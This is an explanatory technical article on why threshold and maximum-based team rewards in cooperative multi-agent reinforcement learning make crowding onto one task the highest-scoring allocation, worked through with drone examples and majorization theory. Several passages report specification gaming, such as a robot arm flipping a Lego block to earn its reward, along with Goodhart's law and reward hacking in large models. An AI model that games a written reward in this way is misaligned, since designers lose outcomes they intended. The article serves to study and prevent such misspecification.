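# How threshold and maximum-based team rewards push cooperative agents onto one task

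## Team rewards, crowding and Goodhart's law

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs or robots (the agents) learn by trial and error to do a job together. After each attempt, the training system scores what they did as a group and gives every agent that same score, called the team reward. The job often has several tasks, such as sites to survey or items to collect, so the result depends on how the agents divide themselves among the tasks as well as on how well each one works. In the extreme case, called crowding, every agent puts all its effort into one task and the other tasks get none. Team rewards that are given only above a threshold, or that count only the best task, can make crowding the highest-scoring behavior even when the designer wanted the agents to spread out.

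### Agents, tasks and budgets

Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, give a simple model with N agents and M tasks. Each agent has an effort budget of 1, and r_ij is the part of it that agent i spends on task j. Effort is abstract and can stand for troops on a battlefield or for how close a robot has come to a goal. In some versions of the model an agent may split its budget, and in others it has to pick one task. The allocation is the table of all these numbers, with a row for each agent and a column for each task. Amir and colleagues call an allocation "trivial" when every agent spends its entire budget on the same task, which is what crowding means.

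Two rules turn this table into a team reward. The inner aggregator combines the efforts on one task into that task's score, and the outer aggregator combines the M task scores into the team reward. If both rules are sums, the reward is total effort, and it doesn't matter which agent works on which task. Other rules favor particular allocations of agents. Amir and colleagues interpret a maximum in both places to mean that at least one agent should go to at least one goal. A minimum inside and a maximum outside means that "all agents should go to the same goal".

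A threshold reward pays nothing for a task until the effort on it reaches a set level, and then pays in full. It is one kind of stepwise reward, meaning a reward that rises in jumps. (Amir and colleagues use "stepwise" differently, for a reward that arrives at every time step.)

Designers have good reason to use thresholds when partial work is worthless. In level-based foraging, a standard test environment, agents on a grid collect food items, and each item has a level that the combined skill of the agents on its cell must reach before they can collect it. The multi-rover benchmark in *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) also uses a threshold. A site counts only if a minimum number of rovers observe it together, and the team gets its score only at the end of the episode. If a site needs three rovers and only two observe it, they have accomplished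 nothing there, so a reward that gave them two thirds of the credit would misrepresent the task.

The other attraction is that success is easy to check. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, point out that it is often easier to judge whether an agent has achieved an outcome than to specify the outcome explicitly. Much language model training now relies on this, using unit tests or mathematics checkers that pass or fail an answer. But such signals are narrow, according to Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, because they reward the final answer regardless of the steps that led to it.

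Maximum-based rewards have their own rationale. In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) train teams of language-model agents on a reward that is zero unless at least one agent reaches the correct answer. (A successful team also loses a little reward for the text it generates.) They rejected a sum over agents because it would make a bigger team worth more merely because of its size, and an average because it would reward each agent for being right itself, which would encourage the agents to solve the problem separately and then argue their way to a consensus. Their maximum is taken over agents who share one problem, so it gives them a reason to try different approaches. A maximum over tasks instead gives agents no reason to work on any task but the best one, because only that task counts.

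### Goodhart's law and misspecification

Each of these rewards is an attempt to measure the intended objective, which is what the designer wants. Goodhart's law is the general warning about such measures. In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody puts pressure on it to control things. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came later.

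Misspecification in the written reward lets this happen. Wang and colleagues call a reward misspecified whenever it fails to rank outcomes in the same order as the true objective. Doubling every score would not make a reward misspecified, because the ranking would stay the same.

Krakovna and colleagues describe a single-agent case in which designers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward without stacking the blocks. They attribute the failure to the specification, not the learning algorithm, which had worked well. They add that a stronger algorithm may find loopholes that a weaker one would miss, so better learning makes a correct reward more important.

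The damage from optimising a flawed reward is less certain than Goodhart's law suggests. In reinforcement learning, the law predicts that as training optimises the written reward more strongly, performance on the true reward first rises and then falls. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for that fall in a large set of small simulated problems with one agent. They found it in 19.3% of their experiments and call it common but not universal. Because they drew both rewards at random, the figure does not estimate how often a reward that a person wrote for a purpose goes wrong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the form depends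 on how often very large discrepancies between the measure and the goal occur.

### Four drones and four sites

Four drones have to survey four sites, and each drone goes to one site. If s_j drones go to site j, the designer values the result at the sum of √s_j over the four sites. The square root gives diminishing returns, because the first drone at a site adds 1 and the second adds only 0.41. Diminishing returns are a reasonable default for work that agents can share. *Choose Your Battles* (2025), which models agents who choose among tasks, assumes that progress on a task rises less than proportionally with total effort, or at best proportionally if working together has no overhead.

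Suppose the designer sets the reward to the largest s_j, perhaps because one thoroughly surveyed site is easy to verify. In the model's terms, the inner aggregator adds up the drones at each site and the outer aggregator takes the maximum across sites.

| Drones at the four sites | Intended value (sum of √s_j) | Written reward (largest s_j) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 (spreading) | 4 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 1, 0 | 3.41 | 2 |
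| 2, 2, 0, 0 | 2.83 | 2 |
| 3, 1, 0, 0 | 2.73 | 3 |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 (crowding) | 2 | 4 |

The designer values spreading at 4 and crowding at 2, but the written reward scores them 1 and 4. Apart from one tie, the right-hand column reverses the designer's ranking of all five allocations. The tie is a small, separate fault. Wang and colleagues describe written rewards as compressed versions of what people want, in which quite different behaviours receive the same score. Here, that happens because the maximum ignores every site except the fullest.

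Once all four drones are in the field, one drone can raise the largest s_j only by moving to the fullest site from one that is emptier or equally full, and every such move lowers the sum of square roots. A team that starts out spread therefore gets worse from the first step, without the early improvement that Goodhart's law usually predicts. Crowding here is a degenerate allocation, one that scores well on the written reward and badly on the intended objective.

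A threshold can have the same effect. If a site gave a reward of 1 only when all four drones were there, the team would get 0 by spreading out and 1 by crowding onto one site. Lower thresholds give different results, and the exact conditions depend on the curvature of the two aggregators.

### When crowding is right

Crowding is a fault only if the intended objective favors spreading, as the square root does here. If the value of a site were s_j squared, each extra drone would add more than the last. Crowding would then be worth 16 and spreading 4, so the designer should want all four drones at one site. If the value were s_j, crowding and spreading would be worth the same.

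Some jobs require the whole team to work on one task. If four robots have to lift a beam that three cannot move, a reward that pays only when all four have hold of the same beam accurately describes the job, and a team that spreads itself over four beams has failed. This reward has the same form as the drones' threshold of four, but the situation it describes is different.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works out a less obvious case. A victim is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and each of two rescuers gets a private signal that is right 80% of the time. The team scores 10 if both enter the right door and −10 if both enter the wrong one, and it loses points if they split up. With a penalty of 20 for splitting up, their best strategy is to ignore their signals and always enter the same fixed door, for an expected score of 0; following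 the signals gives −0.4. With a penalty of 2, following the signals gives 5.36, although the rescuers then split up about a third of the time. An observer of the high-penalty case would see both rescuers disregard good information and enter the same door, but this is correct behavior if the penalty of 20 matches the actual harm of splitting up.

### Three routes to crowding

A team that crowds when its designer wanted it spread may have got there in different ways, and they call for different remedies.

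The written reward may rank crowding highest, as it does for the drones under the largest s_j, where crowding earns 4 and spreading earns 1. Agents that crowd have then solved the problem the designer set. Longer training or more capable agents will still produce crowding, probably sooner, and only a different reward will help.

Crowding may also be an equilibrium even when spreading out would earn a higher reward. An equilibrium is an allocation in which no agent can raise its own reward by changing only its own behaviour. Garrido-Merchán proves that with a shared reward the best joint behaviour is always an equilibrium, but that an equilibrium can be worse than the best by any margin. The proof uses two agents, each choosing action 0 or 1. If both choose 0 the team gets 0, if both choose 1 it gets K, and if they differ it loses P. Here 0 can represent staying at a shared site and 1 leaving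 for one's own post. The crowded pair would gain K by leaving together, but an agent that leaves alone makes the team lose P, so neither moves. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) observes more generally that coordination failures can be stable and hard to escape, even among agents who share their goals.

The drones would not get stuck in this way if their reward were the intended sum of √s_j, because one drone leaving the crowd raises the total from 2 to 2.73, and the next departure can raise it again. A threshold removes the gain from the first departure. If each site added 1 to the reward once two drones had reached it, the total would be 1 with every drone at the same site and 2 with a pair at each of two sites, but the first drone to leave the crowd would not change the total.

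The learning method can also cause crowding, for reasons that have little to do with the reward. Engineers often train one policy (the rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does) and put a copy of it in every agent. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where sharing a policy hurts the team. An even number n of agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team gets a reward of 1 only when the first half of the agents choose one number and the second half choose the other. Agents with separate policies can get the reward every time. Agents that share a policy and see the same thing can do no better than toss a fair coin each, which succeeds with probability 2/2ⁿ, or 1/8 for four agents and 1/512 for ten. If the shared policy has no randomness, every agent does the same thing and the team never gets the reward.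 Four drones with the correct reward and a shared policy without randomness would all fly to one site, for a value of 2. If each picked a site at random, they would average about 3.24, still short of 4.

Copies of one language model can make the same choices even when they aren't rewarded for it. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes 30 agents that started work at the same time on a shared game, 18 of which gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, researchers asked each agent in a swarm to create something impressive, and over half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws scenes by following rays of light) or a compiler able to compile itself. Those agents duplicated work even though they could talk to one another. Neither experiment involved a threshold or maximum-based reward, so the results are evidence that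 copies tend to choose alike, but not of how a team reward affects them.

Real cases can mix a learning problem with a reward problem. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Sample-Efficient Multiagent Coordination* (2019) describes two rovers that should together observe two sites. The second rover can reach only one of them. The team reward was correct, but it came so rarely that training on it alone taught the rovers nothing useful. Adding a reward for closeness to the nearest site taught them to navigate, but the first rover then headed for the site nearer to it, which was the only one its partner could reach. The extra reward fixed the learning problem but made the total reward misspecified.

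Watching the agents will not always show whether they are crowding because the reward is bad or are stuck under a good one. The best-scoring joint behaviour is itself an equilibrium, so the team looks just as settled in either case. To tell the cases apart, the designer can compute the written reward for the crowded allocation and for the spread allocation they wanted. If the crowded allocation scores higher, the reward has to change. If the spread allocation scores higher, the reward may be sound, and the team may need only a better way of learning or better credit, meaning a signal that reflects what each agent itself contributed.

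## Theory: when the best-scoring allocation puts every agent on one task

Computing the reward as written for a crowded team and for a spread one shows which scores higher, but only in that case. Amir and colleagues give conditions that cover whole families of rewards, based on the curvature of the inner and outer aggregators. Their conditions address when a team scores more if its agents behave differently from one another, which is a slightly different question from whether crowding scores best. Answering the first question often answers the second, but there are exceptions, including some common threshold rewards.

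### The model

Let a_j be the column of the allocation table for task j, that is, the list (r_1j, ..., r_Nj) of what each of the N agents puts into it. The team reward is

R = U(T_1(a_1), ..., T_M(a_M)),

where T_j is the inner aggregator for task j and U is the outer aggregator. Amir and colleagues require both to be symmetric, so that swapping two inputs changes nothing, and never to fall when one of their inputs rises. Symmetry makes the agents interchangeable. If some agents were better than others at certain tasks, the team would have an obvious reason to divide the work, whatever the shape of the reward. The second requirement means that an agent never does harm by using its whole budget, so every row of the table can be taken to add up to 1.

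The total effort over all tasks is then always N, so only its distribution can vary. It can be uneven among the agents on one task or among the tasks. Suppose each of the four drones spends a quarter of its time at each of the four sites. Every site gets a total of 1, and every column is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). If each drone goes to a site of its own instead, the totals are the same, but each column now has a single 1 and three 0s, which is as uneven as a column with that total can be. If all four drones crowd onto one site, the site totals are 4, 0, 0 and 0, but the busy site's column is (1, 1, 1, 1), which is perfectly even. The curvature of T determines how unevenness among the agents on one task affects the reward, and the curvature of U determines how unevenness among the tasks affects it.

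### Majorization

Mathematicians compare the unevenness of two lists by majorization. The first list majorizes the second if they have the same total and, for every k, the k largest entries of the first add up to at least as much as the k largest of the second. The running totals of (3, 1, 0, 0) are 3, 4, 4, 4, and those of (2, 2, 0, 0) are 2, 4, 4, 4, so (3, 1, 0, 0) majorizes (2, 2, 0, 0). You can also see this by moving one drone from the site with three to the site with one, which turns the first list into the second.

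The five ways to place four drones form a single chain under this ordering:

(4, 0, 0, 0), (3, 1, 0, 0), (2, 2, 0, 0), (2, 1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 1, 1),

where each list majorizes those after it. Larger teams don't always line up so neatly. With six drones at three sites, the running totals of (4, 1, 1) are 4, 5, 6 and those of (3, 3, 0) are 3, 6, 6, so neither majorizes the other.

A function is Schur-convex if it never falls as a list becomes more uneven in this sense, and Schur-concave if it never rises. Either property is strict if the value always changes, except when the numbers are only reordered. The sum of squares is strictly Schur-convex, with values 4, 6, 8, 10 and 16 from the even end of the chain to the crowded end. The designer's sum of square roots is strictly Schur-concave and falls from 4 to 2 along the same chain. The maximum is Schur-convex but not strictly, since (2, 2, 0, 0)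 and (2, 1, 1, 0) both give 2.

If a function applies the same curve g to each input and adds the results, it is Schur-convex when g is convex and Schur-concave when g is concave.

### Three theorems

Amir and colleagues state their results in terms of the heterogeneity gain, ΔR, which is the best reward when agents may act differently minus the best reward when their rows in the table must be identical.

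Their Theorem 3.1 applies when every T_j is strictly Schur-convex, so that task scores favor specialists, and U strictly increases in each task score. Then either the gain is positive or every best identical-row allocation is a crowded one. The proof starts with a best identical-row allocation in which the agents split their time, then fills the tasks one after another, keeping each task's total fixed. The first agent works on the first task until that task reaches its total, then moves on to the next, and the second agent takes over when the first agent's budget runs out. The agents' rows are no longer identical, so at least one column is now uneven. An uneven column majorizes the even column with the same total, so at least one task score rises, none falls, and the reward goes up.

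For example, let T_j be the sum of the squared efforts at site j, and let U be the sum of the square roots of the task scores. Four drones with identical rows score 2 however they split their time, and four drones at four separate sites score 4, so the gain is 2. If U is the plain sum instead, putting all four drones at one site and spreading them out both score 4, so the gain is zero. If U is the sum of squares, crowding them at one site scores 16 and spreading them out still scores 4, so the theorem's second possibility, a crowded optimum, does occur.

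A corollary gives conditions under which putting every agent on one task is never the best allocation. Suppose that T_j sums g(effort) over agents and U sums h(task score) over tasks, where g is strictly convex, h is strictly concave and increasing, and g(0) = h(0) = 0. Then the gain is always positive. With all N agents on one task, the team scores h(N·g(1)). If one agent moves to an empty task, the score rises to h((N−1)·g(1)) + h(g(1)) because h has diminishing returns.

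Theorem 3.2 covers the opposite inner curvature. If every task score T_j is Schur-concave, the gain is zero. Replacing each column of any allocation with its average gives every agent the same share of each task. The task totals stay the same and each row still adds up to 1. No task score falls, so the reward doesn't fall either. A team of identical agents can therefore always match the best mixed team. This argument requires agents that can split their budgets, so the theorem doesn't apply to drones that must each pick one site.

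The gain can be zero even when crowding is not the best allocation. Under the reward Σ√s_j, the four drones can reach the maximum of 4 by each spending a quarter of its time at each site. The gain is zero because the drones behave identically, but they cover the sites equally. When the reward is the largest s_j, the gain is also zero, and here crowding is the best allocation. Identical behavior is the same as crowding only when each agent must pick a single task. In that case, ΔR is exactly the reward the team loses by crowding on the best available task, so a gain of zero means that no allocation beats crowding.

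Theorem 3.3 comes closest to a direct statement about crowding. It assumes that a task with no effort scores zero, that no score is negative, and that the task scores always add up to the same constant C. Under these assumptions, the gain is zero if U is strictly Schur-convex. The proof also shows that crowding is an optimal allocation. The list (C, 0, ..., 0) majorizes every other list of non-negative numbers with total C, so U is largest there, and the team can produce that list by putting everyone on task 1.

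The constant-sum assumption is strong because, with three or more tasks, only scores proportional to total effort satisfy it. Suppose agents split a fixed amount of effort among three tasks, then move all the effort on task 2 to task 1. Task 3's score doesn't change, so task 1's new score must equal the sum of the old scores for tasks 1 and 2. A symmetric, non-decreasing score that adds up this way is a multiple of total effort. The theorem therefore covers rewards that depend only on how much effort each task gets, and for those rewards strict Schur-convexity makes crowding the only optimum.

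Without that assumption, spreading out can earn the highest reward even when the outer rule is convex, so the rule's curvature alone isn't enough to predict crowding. Let T_j be the largest single effort at site j, and let U be the sum of squared task scores. With one drone at each of four sites, the scores are (1, 1, 1, 1) and the reward is 4. With all four drones at one site, the scores are (1, 0, 0, 0) and the reward is 1. For a fixed total score, U is higher when the scores are unequal, but spreading raises the total from 1 to 4, which has a larger effect on the reward. Amir and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between the distribution of the scores and their total, and recommend curvature as a rule of thumb where the assumption fails.

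### Rewards that depend only on total effort

Many threshold rewards depend on agents' efforts only through the task's total, s_j. Such a task score is both Schur-convex and Schur-concave across agents, because majorization compares only columns with equal totals, and the score is the same for all of them. Theorem 3.2 then implies that the heterogeneity gain is zero for agents that can split their budgets, whether the best allocation spreads effort across tasks or puts it all on one. The shape of the reward across tasks determines which of these allocations is best.

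The reward here is Σh(s_j), with the same increasing curve h for every task. If h is convex, its graph between 0 and N lies on or below the straight line joining its endpoints. Because the totals s_j add up to N, the line's values at those totals sum to h(N) + (M−1)·h(0). This is the crowded score, so no allocation can beat crowding. If h is concave, the average of the values h(s_j) is at most h(N/M), the value at the average effort, so equal totals are best. If agents can't split their budgets, the best totals are as close to equal as whole numbers allow. So for the four drones, crowding beats spreading under s², which is convex, and loses to it under √s, which is concave.

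The best allocation jumps from spreading agents across tasks to crowding them onto one as soon as h changes from concave to convex. With h(s) = s^0.9, crowding scores 3.48 and spreading scores 4. With h(s) = s^1.1, crowding scores 4.59 and spreading still scores 4. Two nearly identical curves can therefore have opposite optima, although the difference in reward between the two allocations is small when the curve is nearly straight.

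Amir and colleagues apply their theory to Colonel Blotto, a classic game in which players divide troops among battlefields, used to model elections and other contests for resources. In their team version, N colonels each have one unit of troops and face an opponent with a fixed random strategy. The expected score on a battlefield is its value times the probability that the colonels' combined force is larger than the opponent's. Amir and colleagues conclude that the heterogeneity gain is zero, because one colonel sending x troops has the same effect as two colonels sending x/2 each.

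That result doesn't settle whether the team should gather all its troops on one battlefield. That depends on h(s), here the probability that the opponent has sent fewer than s troops. Suppose four colonels face four equally valuable battlefields. If the opponent's force on each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4, h is a straight line and every allocation wins one battlefield on average. If the opponent always has 3.5 units on each, colonels who can't divide their troops win nothing unless all four go to the same battlefield. If the opponent's force is usually near some middle value, h is S-shaped, convex at first and concave later.

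Amir and colleagues also consider colonels whose troops work poorly together, so that two half-units from different colonels are worth less than one unit from a single colonel. The inner aggregator is then strictly Schur-convex, and by Theorem 3.1 the gain is positive unless the best allocation with identical rows is crowded.

### Hard thresholds

Suppose a task pays 1 when its total effort reaches a level L, and nothing below that. N agents can bring at most floor(N/L) tasks up to the level, where floor means rounding down, and of course no more than M. For four drones and four sites the rewards are:

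| Drones at the four sites | L = 1 | L = 2 | L = 3 | L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 (spreading) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 (crowding) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rows follow the majorization chain, so each column shows how the reward changes as the allocation becomes more uneven. At L = 1 the reward never rises, and spreading the agents out is best. At L = 2 it rises and then falls, so it is neither Schur-convex nor Schur-concave, and splitting the agents into two pairs is best. At L = 3 and L = 4 it never falls.

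At L = 3, however, crowding only ties for first place, because three drones are enough to earn the reward and the fourth can go anywhere. Sending the fourth to another site would raise the designer's value, Σ√s_j, from 2 to 2.73, but the written reward would stay the same. Crowding is the unique optimum only at L = 4.

Crowding is among the best allocations when floor(N/L) is 1, which means that L is more than half of N and at most N. If each agent picks one task, crowding is the only best allocation when L is greater than N−1 and at most N, because at any lower L at least one agent could leave without lowering the score. If agents can split their budgets, crowding is the only best allocation only when L = N, because any lower L leaves them some effort to spend elsewhere. If L is greater than N, all allocations tie at zero.

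A threshold of half the team size or less can still be misspecified. At L = 2, two pairs score best and full spreading scores nothing, although the designer values full spreading at 4 and two pairs at 2.83. Because the threshold favors groups of L drones, a fixed level becomes less likely to cause crowding as the team grows. Twelve drones with L = 4 and enough sites can form three groups and score 3, against 1 for crowding. A larger team doesn't help if the level is defined as a share of the team. If a site counts only when 80% of the drones are there, no team of any size can complete two sites, so crowding is always among the best allocations.

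Level-based foraging, the test environment with food items on a grid, has thresholds of this kind, but an item of level L also gives a reward of L. Amir and colleagues analyze a single step of it with equally skilled agents. Each agent can stand on only one cell at a time, so agents that behave identically all go to the same item. If all M items have the same level L, and L divides N, the agents can form N/L groups that are each just strong enough for one item, and the heterogeneity gain is L·(min{M, N/L} − 1). For example, four agents facing four items of level 2 can split up and collect two items for a reward of 4, but if they all go to the same item, they get a reward of 2. If the items have level 4, the agents can form only one group, so there is no gain.

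When the levels differ, Amir and colleagues expect a positive gain whenever the agents can split up to collect a set of items worth more than the best single item. Suppose four agents face items of levels 4, 1, 1 and 1. They earn 4 if they all go to the large item and only 3 if they collect all the small ones, so crowding is best. If the large item is level 3 instead, sending three agents to it and one to a small item earns 4, while crowding earns 3. Choosing which items to collect is a version of the knapsack problem, the problem of packing the most valuable set of objects into a limited space.

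### Smooth thresholds

A hard threshold gives a team no credit for getting close, so a designer may prefer a curve that rises gradually. One such curve is

h(s) = s²/(s² + a²),

which starts flat, reaches ½ when s = a and levels off towards 1. It is convex for small s and concave for larger s, so neither half of the earlier argument covers it.

The important quantity is a task's reward per unit of effort, h(s)/s = s/(s² + a²), which grows until s = a and then shrinks. On a graph of h, a straight line from the origin just touches the curve at s = a. The line's slope there, h(s)/s, must equal the curve's slope, h′(s) = 2a²s/(s² + a²)². Setting them equal gives s² + a² = 2a², so s = a and the line has slope 1/(2a).

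No task can pay more than s/(2a), since the curve never rises above this line. The whole team can therefore earn at most N/(2a), and it reaches that limit if it puts exactly a units of effort into each of N/a tasks. For four drones and four sites:

| a | Spreading (1, 1, 1, 1) | Two pairs (2, 2, 0, 0) | Crowding (4, 0, 0, 0) | Upper limit, N/(2a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **2.00** | 1.60 | 0.94 | 2.00 |
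| 2 | 0.80 | **1.00** | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.40 | **0.50** | 0.50 |

In each row, the best allocation reaches the limit, so no other allocation can beat it. Changing only the midpoint of the curve shifts the best allocation from spreading agents across tasks, to grouping them in pairs, to putting them all on one task.

When N/a isn't a whole number, the best plan for this curve still splits effort equally among some number m of tasks and gives none to the rest, for a reward of mN²/(N² + m²a²). Putting every agent on one task beats splitting them into two equal groups when a is greater than N/√2, about 71% of the team size, and it then beats every other allocation too. For four drones, this threshold is about 2.83.

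Smoothing a threshold can therefore make crowding worse. With a hard threshold at 3, the fourth drone could go anywhere without affecting the reward. With the smooth curve at a = 3, putting all four drones on one site scores 0.64, a three-and-one split scores 0.60 and two pairs score 0.62. Crowding used to tie with the three-and-one split, but it now scores higher because the curve is nearly flat for the first drone on an empty site, so the fourth drone adds more by joining the other three.

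Operations researchers have studied the same problem as maximizing a sum of sigmoids, or S-shaped curves. In *Hybrid Combinatorial Optimization*, Srivastava and Bullo consider a person who has a fixed time T to watch several camera feeds, and whose accuracy on each feed is an S-shaped function of the time spent on it. They find that the best plan gives each feed either no time or more than some critical amount. If all the feeds have the same curve f, then m feeds should share the time equally and the rest should get none, where m maximizes m·f(T/m).

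That conclusion is slightly too broad, because a curve that is already steep at zero can favor unequal shares. For example, a curve's slope might rise steadily from 1 to 1.1 as effort goes from 0 to 1, then fall steadily to almost nothing at 1.5. With 1.8 units of effort for two tasks, equal shares score 1.881, but shares of 1.01 and 0.79 score 1.882. The equal-shares rule does hold for s²/(s² + a²), where the best way to divide any two tasks' combined effort is either half each or everything on one.

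The tangent line also appears in *Continuous Equality Knapsack with Probit-Style Objectives* (Fravel, Hildebrand and Travis, 2022). The problem came from drawing electoral districts in the United States, where the estimated probability that a district elects a Black representative is an S-shaped function of the Black share of its voters. The paper covers S-curves that are symmetric about their midpoint, with a cap on how much each district can receive. When the number of active districts doesn't have to be whole, one candidate solution puts each active district at the tangent point and leaves the others at zero. The number of active districts is then the total divided by the tangent point, which corresponds to N/a for the drones.

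The problem is much harder when tasks have different curves. *Maximizing a Sum of Sigmoids* (Udell and Boyd, 2014) proves that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known fast method works in every case. Udell and Boyd's method replaces the first part of each curve with a tangent line, which makes the problem concave and easy to solve, and then repeatedly divides the range of possible allocations to narrow down the answer. If a single budget is the only constraint, solving the concave problem alone gives an allocation whose score falls short of the best by at most the largest gap between any one task's curve and its line. In an example with 36 auction bids, almost every bid in the solution was either at its minimum or on the concave part of its curve. Udell and Boyd consider this typical of allocation problems, in which the best plan either funds an item properly or abandons it. They also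 note that S-curves can approximate a step arbitrarily closely, so hard thresholds are the limiting case of the same theory.

Crowding therefore depends more on where the tangent point lies than on whether the curve is S-shaped. A team with many times the effort that one task needs will work on several tasks, though perhaps fewer than the designer wanted. But if one task can absorb most of the team's effort before returns start to fall, the best-scoring plan is for agents to crowd onto it.

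### Minimum, mean and maximum

Amir and colleagues also work out the heterogeneity gain for all nine ways of choosing the inner and outer aggregators from minimum, mean and maximum. For agents that each pick one task, they find a gain of zero in six of the nine. In some of those six, crowding is the only best allocation, and in others every allocation scores the same. The table shows which cases are which for four agents and four tasks, with the reward for crowding and then the reward for spreading in brackets.

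| | Inner minimum | Inner mean | Inner maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Outer minimum** | permitted (0, 0) | ruled out (0, 0.25) | ruled out (0, 1) |
| **Outer mean** | forced (0.25, 0) | permitted (0.25, 0.25) | ruled out (0.25, 1) |
| **Outer maximum** | forced (1, 0) | forced (1, 0.25) | permitted (1, 1) |

An inner minimum gives a task a score of 1 if all four agents are on it and 0 otherwise. With an outer mean or maximum, the team can score only by putting all four on one task. With an outer minimum, every allocation scores 0, because even putting all four on one task leaves the other three tasks at 0.

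An inner mean scores a task by the fraction of the team working on it. Taking the outer maximum of these fractions gives the drones' "largest s_j" reward divided by four. This reward is highest only when the whole team works on one task, which scores 1, while three agents together score 0.75. With an inner maximum, one agent is enough to give a task full score. If the outer rule is also a maximum, the team gets 1 wherever its agents go. The agents then have no incentive to crowd, so if they do, there must be another reason, such as the way they learned. Both rewards can be described as a "maximum", which makes them easy to confuse in a written specification.

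The result depends on how the outer and inner rules compare in the order minimum, mean, maximum. If the outer rule comes later than the inner rule, the best-scoring allocation must put every agent on one task. If it comes earlier, the best-scoring allocation cannot do so. If the two rules are the same, all allocations score equally.

Two entries change if agents can split their budgets. With two minimums, each agent can give a quarter of its effort to every task, for a reward of 0.25. Crowding still scores 0, so it is ruled out, although the heterogeneity gain is zero. With an inner minimum and an outer mean, the reward is 0.25 whenever all four agents divide their effort the same way, including an equal split across the tasks, so crowding is no longer forced. Only the maximum of minimums and the maximum of means still force it.

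### The softmax family

Amir and colleagues use formulas with an adjustable parameter to cover the cases between these extremes. One, which they call softmax, is a weighted average that gives each input x_i a weight proportional to e^(t·x_i). At t = 0 it is the ordinary mean. As t grows it approaches the maximum, and as t becomes very negative it approaches the minimum.

Suppose there are N agents and N tasks, the inner aggregator is a softmax with parameter t, and the outer one is a softmax with parameter τ. Let σ(x) = e^x/(e^x + N − 1), which increases with x. A team with every agent on the same task scores σ(τ), and a team with one agent on each task scores σ(t). Putting every agent on one task therefore scores higher exactly when τ > t, which is a continuous version of the pattern in the table. For agents that can split their budgets, Theorem 3.4 uses the same quantities to bound the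 heterogeneity gain. The gain is zero if t ≤ 0. If t > 0, it is at least σ(t) − 1/N when τ ≤ 0, and at least σ(t) − σ(τ) when τ > 0. With four agents, t = 5 and τ = 0, the gain is at least 0.98 − 0.25 = 0.73.

Amir and colleagues describe the softmax as strictly Schur-convex for every positive t. This is wrong for three or more agents. At t = 10, the softmax is about 0.992 for efforts (1, 0.6, 0.3) and about 0.995 for efforts (1, 0.5, 0.4). Both lists add up to 1.9 and the first majorizes the second, so a Schur-convex function would be at least as large for the first.

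This happens because a softmax is an average. When one agent is already giving its full effort, a second agent at 0.6 has enough weight to pull the average down, while at 0.5 it has much less weight. Extra effort can therefore lower the score. At t = 10, two agents with efforts (1, 0) score 0.99995, but if the second raises its effort to 0.6, they score 0.993. This violates the model's requirement that an aggregator's value never fall when an input rises.

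The consequences are limited. The proofs of Theorems 3.1 and 3.2 compare a column only with the perfectly even column of the same total, and a softmax with positive t scores every uneven column above the even one. It therefore meets the proofs' requirements as an inner aggregator, but not as an outer one, because the proofs also rely on U never falling. The bounds in Theorem 3.4 are still correct, and direct calculation confirms them without the curvature claim. However, a designer can't assume that each step towards a more uneven column raises the score under a softmax with positive t.

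Two other formulas in the same paper do behave as described. The power sum, Σx_i^t, is strictly Schur-convex for t above 1 and strictly Schur-concave for t between 0 and 1. The log-sum-exp, (1/t)·ln Σe^(t·x_i), is strictly Schur-convex for positive t and strictly Schur-concave for negative t. Neither formula's value falls when an agent works harder. If a designer applies either formula to the total efforts s_j, crowding every agent onto one task is the only optimum when the formula is strictly Schur-convex. When it is strictly Schur-concave and the agents can split their budgets, an even spread is the only optimum.

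## Theory: why agents can stay crowded when spreading would score more

Even when spreading out earns the highest reward, agents still have to discover this by trial and error, and they may start out crowded on one task. Amir and colleagues' heterogeneity gain compares the best possible rewards, and they acknowledge that learning agents don't always reach them. Whether a crowd breaks up depends largely on how the score changes when the first agent leaves.

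### When the first departure lowers the score

Suppose four agents each choose one of three tasks. Task A pays 1 if all four attend, and tasks B and C each pay 1 if at least two attend. Moving one agent at a time from the crowd on A to the best allocation gives these rewards:

| Agents at A, B, C | Team reward |
|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 (crowding) | 1 |
| 3, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 2, 2, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 1 |
| 0, 2, 2 | 2 |

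Crowding on A is a strict equilibrium, because any agent that leaves alone cuts the team's reward from 1 to 0. If two agents leave together for B, the reward stays at 1, and it doesn't rise above 1 until all four have left A. Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which the players want the same outcome but each player's best choice depends on what the others do.

Learning agents explore, meaning they sometimes try an action other than the one they currently think best. Suppose each agent goes to A nine times in ten and otherwise picks one of the three tasks at random. In about 22% of attempts, exactly one agent is away from A and the team scores 0. The team scores 2 only if all four leave and form two pairs, which happens about once in 135,000 attempts. So nearly all the evidence the agents get about leaving A suggests that it is a mistake.

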